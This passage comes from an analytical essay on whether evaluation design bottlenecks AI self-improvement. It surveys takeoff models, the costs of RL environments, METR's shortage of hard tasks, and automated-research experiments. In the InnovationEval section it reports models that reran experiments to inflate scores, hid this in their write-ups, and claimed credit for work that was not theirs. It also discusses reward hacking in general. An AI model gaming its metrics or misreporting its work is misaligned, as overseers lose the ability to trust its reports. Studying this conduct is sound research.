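Anyone repeating this exercise for evaluations would face the same choice of unit. AI has made it much cheaper to produce a task with a grader attached, but a task that is still hard for the newest model, and whose score people trust, has probably become more expensive, as the cost of human baselines suggests. An economist using the same lab's records might therefore find evaluations plentiful and easy to substitute when counting all tasks, but scarce and hard to substitute when counting only the hard ones. Hard tasks are probably the better unit, because a lab learns little from tasks its model has mastered.

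### Coding and research taste as separate inputs

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, splits research labour in two. In its AI Futures Model, coding labour and compute combine to produce experiments, with an elasticity a little below 1. Research taste then determines how much the company learns from them:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

In the model, software improves in proportion to research effort, and more slowly as good ideas run out. Research taste is set at 1 for the median human researcher and about 3.7 for a one-in-a-thousand researcher. AI's taste rises with effective compute, and AI replaces the researchers it has overtaken.

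Evaluation design falls partly under coding, which covers its engineering, and partly under taste, which is closest to the judgement it requires. Because the model multiplies taste by experiments, a company in the model can always make up for poor taste by running more experiments. That is reasonable for choosing between experiments, since a lab that picks badly can try more of them. It is less reasonable for evaluations, because running more experiments scored on a misleading measure mostly produces more misleading results.

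The project's forecasts have moved a lot this year. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep even if it meant losing all its human software engineers. By August, the three forecasters' medians ranged from November 2027 to January 2030 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They had also changed the model so that software improvements take effect only after a training run, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

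The November forecasts are about research as a whole. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

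Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found progress running at about 1.9 times its earlier rate. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the extra speed. Since 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would raise the rate of progress to about 1.7 times what it was. Even in the most aggressive version of the model, this had less than a 4% chance of happening by November. When Lifland and colleagues keep only the model runs that match this speedup, the median date for the superhuman researcher is February 2027. Simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

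*前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news account from 凤凰网, reports that METR measured progress on an index that combines many tests, most of which have clear goals and checkable results. Anthropic's models used to gain about 15 points a year on this index and now gain about 29, which is about 1.9 times as fast. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio is 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

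The evidence for the acceleration comes mainly from well-specified tasks, but a superhuman researcher would also have to decide how to measure progress on tasks that are not well specified. If AI learns evaluation design more slowly than it learns well-specified tasks, scores on the index could keep rising at the new rate while the milestone arrives later than the extrapolations suggest. The late-2027 forecast, which is based on Anthropic's own figures for how much of its research AI has automated, depends less on tests of well-specified tasks.

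### Other limits that models used to leave out

Three papers from 2026 each add a limit that earlier models lacked, and evaluation design fits into each of them to a different degree.

In Tadepalli's model, where some research tasks remain human-only, an explosion has two requirements. The cost of running AI has to fall fast enough for AI to supply more and more labour, and the human-only share of tasks has to shrink fast enough that people don't hold the explosion back. Each requirement has a returns parameter that must be above 1, which Tadepalli estimates at 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for the shrinking human-only share. In simulations that allow for uncertainty in the inputs, an explosion occurs 49% of the time, and efficiency is the tighter constraint 80% of the time.

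The estimate of 3.45 gives only weak support to the view that AI will soon take over evaluation design, which would be part of the human-only share, because the estimate rests on how long tasks take people. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none above it, and that each doubling of that length removes about 60% of the remaining human work. The lengths come from 96 tasks that METR uses to test AI, which need clear scoring. Choosing what a grader should reward might take an experienced researcher only an hour, so the model would count it as automated long before AI can do week-long coding tasks, even though it might still be beyond an AI that can do them.

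If people had to do 1% of research tasks forever, the second requirement would eventually fail, so there would be no explosion by Tadepalli's definition. But at the baseline elasticity, research capacity could still grow about 130,000-fold before reaching its limit.

At Epoch AI, Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, starts from the observation that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. The extra input is the capacity to organise research discussed in the previous section, which Trammell treats as a technology. There are three cases:

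- If the technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual models are right.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than AI software as a whole, an explosion still happens, only later.
- If it improves just fast enough to keep up ordinary exponential growth, automation may give a one-off boost to the growth rate without continued acceleration.

This applies to evaluations almost word for word, with target supply in place of the new technology. Trammell also thinks that a lack of researchers was usually the tighter limit in the past, which would explain why historical data contain little evidence about the other limit. The same could be true of evaluations. The experiment Trammell proposes would not help with evaluations, because it would give growing teams of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, with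 the evaluation already in place.

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, looks at how much human effort a project needs as it gets larger. A project consists of E decisions, and people spend effort on specifying what they want, verifying the output, correcting errors and breaking the work into pieces. If ν is the share of decisions for which the AI can't guess what people want, total human effort is

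H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d)·E

where the other three terms are the costs per decision of verifying, correcting and breaking down the work. Better AI makes the terms in brackets smaller, but a project twice as large still needs twice as much human effort unless all four reach zero. In one of Liang's simulations, 30% of decisions are new to the AI. A much more capable AI cuts human effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision, and 0.30 of what remains is specification.

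Specification is the closest any of these models comes to describing evaluation design, but the formula assumes that people specify each decision separately. A reusable evaluation avoids this repetition. Liang allows for such savings, noting that one high-level instruction can settle many later decisions and that automatic tests can make the effort of verification independent of a project's size. The linear rule therefore applies best to work that needs a new evaluation every time, and it probably overstates the human effort needed for work that can reuse old ones.

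### The nearest thing to an evaluation term

None of these models has the supply of evaluations as an input of its own. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, comes closest. Burtsev borrows the idea of a reproduction number from the study of epidemics:

R_AI = χ·a/σ

Here, a is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later AI research, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder (not the elasticity of substitution). The factor χ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the potential gain that survives the whole development process. Gains grow from one round to the next if R_AI is above 1 and shrink toward zero if it is below 1.

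Evaluation is part of χ. Burtsev writes that even a highly autonomous system can have a low χ if its outputs fail evaluation, if nobody can run them safely, or if they never reach the next model. Suppose a is 3 and σ is 2. If every gain survives, R_AI is 1.5 and the process sustains itself. If only 60% survive, R_AI is 0.9 and the process dies out. Poor evaluation could therefore prevent an explosion, which it can't do in a model where it only slows progress.

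But χ also covers human review, secure computing and the work of building improvements into the next model, so a company couldn't conclude from a low value that evaluations were the problem. χ is also a pass rate rather than a measure of how many evaluations are available. Burtsev says that χ may change as research speeds up, but gives no equation for how evaluations get made or how fast a lab uses them up. A bad evaluation wouldn't necessarily lower the pass rate either, because a grader that approves everything would let through all the supposed gains, including those that aren't real.

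Evaluation design could also make each round take longer. In Burtsev's model, if R_AI is 1.5 and a round takes six months, the effect of an improvement can double no faster than about every ten months, however much research the company does. Ord's analysis focuses on how long each round takes. If that time can't fall below some minimum, progress can still be faster than exponential, but it can't go to infinity at a finite date the way it does in the simplest models. If every round needs new evaluations, the time to design them is part of that minimum.

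Ord also mentions that even unlimited compute might not produce AI that is good at work that no algorithm can grade, because much recent progress came from training on automatically graded tasks. A model that tracks only efficiency could show an explosion even if AI got no better at such work.

### Adding evaluation supply to a model

Forethought's model is the easiest to extend. Let E be the target supply, counting only evaluations that are still useful for the current AI, and set both E and research effort R to 1 at the start. Then replace R in the first equation with

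R_E = [s·E^ρ + (1 − s)·R^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where s is the share of evaluation work and ρ again reflects how easily other research makes up for a shortage of evaluations.

E also needs its own equation, and the simplest is E = R^ε. If ε is 1, the supply of evaluations doubles whenever other research effort doubles, and if ε is 0, the supply never grows. The exponent could even be negative, if AI masters old tasks faster than anyone produces new ones.

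When ρ is below 0, the scarcer input eventually limits progress, which keeps accelerating only if ε is above 1/r. With Forethought's median r of 1.2, the supply of evaluations has to grow at least 1.78-fold each time other research effort doubles. When ρ is 0, progress keeps accelerating even if the supply never grows, as long as s is below 1 − 1/r. The table gives both thresholds for several estimates of r above.

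| r | Growth in evaluation supply needed per doubling of other research effort (ρ below 0) | Largest share of evaluation work that allows acceleration with no growth in supply (ρ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 (Tadepalli, efficiency) | 1.91-fold | 7% |
| 1.2 (Forethought, median) | 1.78-fold | 17% |
| 1.89 (language models) | 1.44-fold | 47% |
| 3.6 (Forethought, upper end) | 1.21-fold | 72% |

Evaluations have to nearly keep pace with everything else if r is only just above 1, as the central estimates of Forethought and Tadepalli suggest, but they can fall far behind if r is well above 1.

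The middle column describes the eventual outcome, which may be a long way off. Suppose evaluation work has a 10% share, its supply stays fixed, and other research effort grows a thousandfold. At ρ = −0.2, total effective research effort still rises 271-fold, and software might reach its own limits before the shortage of evaluations mattered much. At ρ = −1, it rises less than tenfold, and the shortage matters almost from the start.

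None of these models includes an estimate of ε, and ρ is just as unknown. To estimate ε, a lab would have to count its usable evaluations over several years, excluding those its models had already mastered or learned to cheat, and compare the growth in that count with the growth of its other research. Whitfill and Wu could look up wages and the rental price of chips, but evaluations have no comparable public price series.

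The extra input doesn't change the forecast in two situations. The first is when ε is 1, because E then always equals R and the new formula reduces to R. The second is when better evaluations multiply research effort, as taste does in the AI Futures Model. A forecaster can then combine the two into one number called taste, and the forecast stays the same as long as the assumed growth in taste accounts for both.

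Forecasts that model evaluation design separately differ from those that count it as part of research taste when evaluations lag behind other research and other research can't easily make up for them. A forecaster who counted evaluation design as part of research taste would then predict too fast a takeoff, and the error would grow as AI did more of the other research.

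## Where evaluations come from now and how much human work they take

Evaluations have no public price series, but Barber and Denain gathered answers about prices for Epoch AI's newsletter from 18 people at AI labs and at start-ups that build RL environments. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. An especially complex software engineering task can cost $20,000, though that is rare. If the whole price paid for skilled work at $50 to $100 an hour, an ordinary task would take 2 to 40 hours.

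### How people build a task

Suppose a lab wants its model to turn raw sales data into a spreadsheet table of revenue by region. Somebody first has to build a working copy of the spreadsheet program for the model to practise in. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Hundreds of tasks can share one copy, so a $300,000 copy that supports 300 tasks adds $1,000 to the cost of each. Coding tasks more often have their own separate environments, because setting one up is cheap.

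Someone who knows the work then writes the instruction, a reference solution, and a grader that compares the model's table with the reference. A second person may solve the task without seeing the answer, to confirm it can be done. The lab also needs to know how hard the task is for its current model. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A model that passes 2% of the time has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts, and a 92% chance in 128. Once the pass rate reaches about 70%, a lab might replace the task with harder ones.

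Someone also has to check the task for loopholes. A model may look up the solution online, or find a later version of the code that already contains the fix. Interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, and one founder said checking for it takes "many many iterations". Much of the labour therefore goes into repairing tasks that are already written.

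Founders and researchers complained more about managing experts, keeping them motivated, and making sure they weren't simply getting a language model to do the work than about finding them. One founder called maintaining quality while scaling up the "number one bottleneck". These problems resemble the limit on organising capacity in Trammell's model, and few people may be able to do the organising. One researcher said the best people for it are probably those who have already created benchmarks that others use.

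### What the spending figures include

More than 35 companies sell RL environments, according to SemiAnalysis. Data suppliers such as Mercor and Surge, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now sell environments too. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, the largest figure reported. Barber and Denain compare this with OpenAI's projected research compute bill for 2026, about $19 billion.

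A vendor's revenue overstates the labour behind it, partly because prices include profit. An exclusive deal also costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one for the same work, and a vendor that sells one environment to five labs is paid five times for building it once.

However, vendor revenue leaves out everything labs build for themselves, and one founder had noticed "substantially more in-housing". Labs' reasons for this include secrecy about what they are training for and their own expertise in fields such as AI research. Vendors' sales are therefore least likely to include the evaluations that matter most to a software intelligence explosion.

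Spending per task may also rise with the cost of training. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assume that a model writes 500,000 tokens (word fragments) in each attempt at a task, at $15 per million tokens. One attempt costs $7.50, so 64 attempts cost $480, and using the task in five training runs costs $2,400. They argue that it makes little sense to save money by buying a poor $100 task and then spend $2,400 training on it. Erdil and his colleagues work at Mechanize, a company that makes such tasks, and in August 2025 they predicted that labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. The prices Barber and Denain heard were mostly lower.

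Their argument depends on compute growing. In a software intelligence explosion, a lab would therefore have less reason to spend more on tasks just to match its compute, but it would still need harder tasks as its models improved.

### How METR ran short of hard tasks

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. To measure it, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't.

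*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks used in these measurements. METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where it lacks reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. Its researchers have spent several person-years collecting these baselines, and the set is still incomplete.

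Reusing the tasks also takes human work. Each new model attempts every task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. The runs should take about a day, but the process typically takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, some tasks turn out to need fixing, and several people have to review runs that may involve reward hacking.

The shortage of hard tasks developed over a few months. When METR released a larger set of tasks in January 2026, it already acknowledged that the set contained relatively few that the newest models couldn't do (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the longest tasks took people about 30 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved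 the estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

In March METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its time horizon at at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder quotes METR as saying this is "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks". In May METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Recruiting programmers and inventing suitable tasks were bigger obstacles to adding harder tasks than money was. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one baseline for a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Fifty baselines at that rate would cost $400,000, which is small next to an AI company's research budget. Lee thinks METR would struggle to find experienced programmers for such tasks, because many would have to leave their jobs to make time. Self-contained tasks of that length are also hard to invent,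 because most work that takes people weeks depends on colleagues and context.

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next major update on 20 November, nearly ten months after the January release. Newsroom America reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, as it had on the original chart, it grew more than fivefold in that time. METR is a small organisation and had other work, including an 11-week assessment of Anthropic, so a better-funded team could probably have been faster.

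Longer tasks will make the delay harder to avoid. A programmer working full time needs four weeks for a 160-hour task and about four months for a 690-hour one. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will grow from 16 hours in March 2026 to about 690 hours by early 2028. For tasks longer than that, the horizon would double before a single person could finish the baseline. Training tasks avoid some of this delay because they don't need a human completion time, but someone still has to show that a very long task is possible, unless a model completes it first.

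METR's shortage of hard tests doesn't seem to have slowed AI companies down. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. METR's experience is good evidence that hard tests take a long time to make. It is weak evidence that a lack of them slows research, because METR tests finished models and labs get their training tasks elsewhere.

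### Signals that need little new design

Labs also use scores that already exist because of other people's work or the nature of the problem. The most important is prediction loss. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, a language model predicts the next piece of a text, and the loss measures how far off the prediction was. The text contains the answer, so nobody has to write a grader.

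Labs still rely on this kind of measure. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published pre-training figures for the company's internal models. 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026) reports that the key measure had fallen to 0.732 for one unreleased model. In 新浪网's *OpenAI首席科学家预警* (2026), the title of Pachocki's essay translates as "Perplexity and Intelligence", and perplexity is another way of expressing prediction loss.

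Prediction loss rewards whatever helps a model predict text, including a great deal of knowledge and some reasoning. It doesn't distinguish true statements from common mistakes, since people write both. It also can't show whether an agent would finish a week-long job, which a lab can only find out by having the agent try.

Existing software comes with tests that developers wrote for their own purposes. A lab can take a program as it stood before a bug was fixed, ask the model to fix the bug, and run the tests. These show whether the program works, but they don't measure the quality of its design, which can vary widely among solutions that pass.

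A finished program can also serve as the grader. In MirrorCode, a set of tasks developed by METR and Epoch AI, a model has to rebuild an existing program so that it behaves like the original. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of 16,000 lines, which Epoch thinks would take a human engineer weeks. Such tasks can be long without anyone designing a long list of success criteria. However, models had apparently mastered part of MirrorCode while people were still building it. The method also works only for programs that already exist, so it can't reward a model for deciding what to build.

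Mathematics offers proof checkers, programs that verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. Combined with a list of open problems, a checker gives a lab very hard tasks with reliable grading. Someone still has to choose what to prove, because a checker doesn't measure whether a theorem is important. Once an open problem has been solved, it is also a weaker test, because later models may have read the solution. Maths tasks were among the first that labs used for RL, but one of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought their use might be shrinking, and another said they don't improve other abilities as much.

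Companies with popular products can get feedback from user behaviour with little extra work. A company that makes a coding tool, such as Cursor, can build training tasks from its users' data and see which suggestions people keep. This feedback rewards what users notice and like, so it is much less useful for mistakes that appear months later, or for choices users never see, such as how the company trains its next model.

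The lab's own research provides the evaluation signal closest to what takeoff models describe. Researchers give agents tasks because they want the work done, then judge whether the result is good enough. The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

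Performance on everyday work is uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures from November. Without help, agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

These records show how agents handle the messy tasks that benchmarks leave out, where they may perform much worse. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the task lengths at which AI should succeed 80% of the time, extrapolated from benchmark scores, with the lengths that OpenAI and Google measured on their own work. The extrapolated lengths are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap may come from the extrapolation, or from researchers giving agents vaguer work as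 they come to trust them more.

Using the lab's own research to grade a model still depends on people, though. A model trained on researchers' decisions learns to produce work they would accept, which may differ from work that turns out to be valuable. The lab could instead wait to see which results lasted, but it would have far fewer scores to train on, and they would arrive much later.

### Cheap to repeat as well as easy to check

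Reinforcement learning needs tasks that have easily checked outcomes and that a model can attempt many times. Each attempt must start from the same conditions, cost little, and produce a score quickly. Coding tasks meet these requirements because a lab can copy a program hundreds of times, let the model change each copy, and run the same tests on all of them.

Training a model on a task can cost much more if each attempt needs a person. With 64 attempts in each of five training runs, a model attempts a task 320 times. If each attempt took an hour of someone's time at $50 an hour, that time would cost $16,000, nearly seven times the $2,400 that Erdil and colleagues estimate for compute. Simulating the person with an AI model is cheaper, but only useful if the simulation is accurate.

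Will Brown of Prime Intellect, a company that runs a public collection of RL environments, gave the example of an agent that entertains a live audience on the streaming site Twitch. To train it, a lab would need a realistic simulation of the audience's chat, which requires a model that can already imitate the audience. An environment that used real people instead couldn't run at the speed or scale RL needs. TBPN Digest (2025), which summarises his interview, adds the example of predicting how a decision at 18 affects someone at 65. Each attempt would take decades, so running them in parallel wouldn't help.

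A lab can measure precisely how well a large training run went, but such a run can take three months or more, so the lab can't repeat it 64 times to teach a model how to choose a training method. It can repeat small runs, and AI speed-running contests, where the goal is to train a small model as quickly as possible, already serve as RL environments. Someone then has to judge whether success on small models will carry over to large ones. Better AI makes the small experiments faster to set up, but only an occasional large run can test that judgement.

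This problem would matter less if skills learned on easily repeated tasks carried over to the rest. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers what technical reason might prevent superintelligence from transforming the world by 2036. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra answered that AI might become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or environment but never generalise properly beyond that. Millidge thinks this unlikely, because RL already produces some generalisation. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, agreed with Millidge's scenario and added that research still gets held up where models have worse judgement or can't check their own work well enough. If Millidge's expectation is right, labs won't need new evaluations for every skill, and the same number of evaluations will support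 more progress.

### A rough share of research effort

A takeoff model that treats evaluation design as a separate input needs a starting value for evaluation design's share of research labour. Public data allow only a crude estimate. The table starts from the $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending. Every other input is an assumption, with values chosen to give a low and a high case. Research payroll includes stock as well as salaries.

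| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on outside environments | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Part that pays for labour | 20% | 50% |
| Outside evaluation labour | $200 million | $500 million |
| Research payroll at the lab | $4 billion | $2 billion |
| Share of payroll for evaluation design | 3% | 15% |
| In-house evaluation labour | $120 million | $300 million |
| Evaluation design as a share of all research labour | 8% | 32% |
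| In-house evaluation design alone | 3% | 12% |

In the low case, evaluation work costs $320 million of the $4.2 billion spent on all research labour, which here means the lab's payroll plus the outside labour. In the high case, it costs $800 million of $2.5 billion. A reasonable range for evaluation's share of research pay is therefore about 8% to 32%. Its share of hours would probably be higher, because contractors usually earn less than a lab's own researchers.

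The last row matters because outside firms mostly produce tasks of kinds the lab has already chosen. AI may take over that production well before it can decide what the lab should measure. Under the strict version of Amdahl's law, if people kept doing all the evaluation work at their present pace, research labour could become at most 3 to 13 times as productive as today. If AI took over everything that outside firms do, the limit would rise to between 8 and 35 times. A lab that reused its evaluations more, or found substitutes for them, could exceed these limits.

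Evaluation design probably takes a larger share of research labour today than it did before AI began to help, because AI has sped up coding a great deal. If the share is now 20%, AI has made everything else twice as fast, and each project needs as much evaluation work as before, then the original share was about 11%. A modeller who used 20% as the starting share would count part of AI's effect twice.

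Better data could narrow the range considerably. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, recommend that companies track how researchers divide their time, along with headcount and the share of research spending that goes to capital. OpenAI has started to look at how its researchers divide their time, in a section of the November instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026). Such a breakdown would supply the in-house figure if it had a category for evaluation design.

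Obtaining the outside figure would require vendors to disclose how much of their revenue pays the people who write and check tasks. Companies have commercial reasons to keep such details private. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

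## What automated research achieves when people set the target, and when they do not

Experiments that give AI agents whole research projects offer some evidence of how far AI research would get if people stopped doing evaluation work, which the cost of that work doesn't show. In some experiments, people chose both the question and the score, and the agents only had to raise the score. In others, the agents had to decide what evidence would settle the question. If a shortage of good targets is holding research back, agents should do well whenever someone gives them a good score to raise, and badly otherwise.

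### Scores that people chose

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 reached an average speed-up of about 3 times, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

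Anthropic cautions that these multiples depend on how much room the starting code leaves for improvement, so they don't mean that real training runs could get 52 times faster. The comparison with people is also limited, because a researcher who reaches a fourfold speedup in a day might get much further in a month. The gap between models is stronger evidence, because all of them took the same test. Anthropic could also still use this one evaluation to measure progress after scores had risen seventeenfold, so designing it was well worth the effort.

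Prime Intellect ran a larger public test of the same sort. It had 18 frontier models work on a small language model's optimiser, the part of the training program that adjusts the model after each step. Each of the 153 runs used eight H200 chips, and the longest lasted eight days, or 1,536 chip-hours. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists Prime Intellect's speed contests among the tests in which agents have beaten expert humans. Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that methods found this way would work at larger scale or be used in real training.

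Anthropic has also given agents an open problem in AI safety, which is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A weak model labels some data, the strong model trains on those labels, and the agents look for training methods that make the strong model as good as possible despite the weak model's mistakes. The score is the share of a performance gap that the method recovers:

gap recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

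The floor is the weak model's score on its own, and the ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, recovering 23% of the gap would mean a score of 64.6%, and recovering 97% would mean 79.4%.

Two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. If the researchers worked ordinary hours, the agents worked about ten times as many hours. The agents proposed and designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

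The set-up suited this way of working. According to Anthropic's technical account, the team picked two small models so that each training run would take less than two hours. The models had three yes-or-no tasks: judging chat answers, checking mathematics and checking code. All reported scores come from test data held out of training, some of it from different datasets, so the agents can't have reached 97% just by memorising examples.

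The result did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's production models, a relevance problem that any small-scale evaluation has. After 800 agent-hours only 3% of the gap was left, so more work on the same score could add very little. A hundred agents in parallel would complete those hours in one working day. People would then have to design the next evaluation, presumably with larger models, longer runs and higher costs. Among the studies in this section, this is the clearest case of agents exhausting a target faster than people would probably replace it.

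A follow-up in August suggests that automated research depends heavily on measures that already exist. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). The agents had to improve several safety benchmarks at once while preserving the model's general ability. Their best methods significantly reduced the failures, and the gains carried over to a benchmark held out of the process. Chen, Wen and Kirchner call it lucky that public benchmarks already measure many such failures. Failures that nobody had learned to measure would have been much harder to include.

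### A chosen score, but no known method

The agents in InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether AI can invent a training method, also had a score to raise. Owen and Bye report that Epoch gave two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access. Each had to develop a new post-training technique that beat a strong existing baseline. Epoch compared their gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO came from a recent human paper that neither model had seen.

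On a generous count, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline. But its method made training much slower, and when Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve on the baseline.

Both models reported better results than these. They reran nearly identical training runs and kept the best, which makes a useless method look useful. If a method has no effect and its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will beat the true average by about 1.5 points. The transcripts show that both models knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. People therefore had to check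 the work even though scoring was automatic.

A lack of ideas doesn't fully explain the failure. Newer models released by the time Epoch finished its write-up had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without attribution. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO, dropped it after several disappointing experiments, and claimed credit for a change that contributed little. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. All of these models still fell short of the paper's result. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well as having them.

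InnovationEval has so far compared agents with only one human method, SDPO. The comparison is demanding because SDPO is a published success, and researchers seldom publish ideas that didn't work. A typical human researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might also have achieved much less than SDPO. But the agents did badly even though people had chosen the score for them and they had more computing time than in Prime Intellect's longest runs.

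### Questions with no score attached

Kirgis and colleagues tested an agent without giving it a score to optimize. They took the central research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 and asked the agent to write a paper answering each one. The original papers' authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation, because the agent works on the same question as the authors without seeing what they found.

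One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how controllable they are. The other was how to detect when a model that predicts from tabular data is given data unlike its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, separate GPU credits, and access to the open web. The authors rejected both papers, scoring the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the tabular data paper 1 out of 6.

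The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical fault without help. Most of the twelve collaborators surveyed beforehand had not expected this. The agents' first hypotheses were also close to the ones the human authors had started with. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, gave up on the most ambitious ones within ten hours, and wrote papers about the negative results. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but stopped after five.

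Many of the experts' objections concerned evaluation design. The reviewer of the personas paper complained that the agent had hand-picked the traits it tested, that its training data was small and poorly justified, and that one of its measures was weak and possibly circular. The reviewer of the other paper objected that the agent had concluded from a few failed signals that no signal could work. In both cases the agent had run its experiments competently, but they couldn't support its conclusions.

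Each agent could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and to three outside AI reviewing tools. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the points the experts later made. For example, it asked how a fixed word list could measure verbosity rather than topic. The agents responded by adding caveats. When the outside tools disagreed, both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one.

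Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at recognising good research than at producing it. If AI reviewers can reliably tell good papers from bad, a lab could use them as graders in reinforcement learning, and progress might be quick. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

Two papers are a small sample. Even if agents could write an acceptable paper three times in four, they would fail twice in a row about 6% of the time. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have favoured their own approach to the question. But scores of 1 and 2 are far from the borderline, and another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, produced nearly all the same failures.

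*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them, and their papers hedged too much. In InnovationEval, where agents had a number to beat, they inflated their results. The models and tasks were different, so the difference in behavior may be a coincidence, but we would expect it if agents are tempted to cheat when given a numerical target and settle for too little when the target is vague.

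In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), the agents also chose the question. People supplied a general procedure and one or two sentences on the research area, and a coding agent produced five papers without further research input. AI reviewers rated the papers favourable or borderline for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, with low marks for novelty and generality. Nobody has calibrated those reviewers against human decisions, so it is uncertain whether human reviewers would agree. The study identifies forming questions that matter as the part of autonomous research that now needs the most work. It also found that the kind of research the agents did depended on the one or two opening sentences, so even a very small human contribution had a large effect on the result.

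### Choosing the next step

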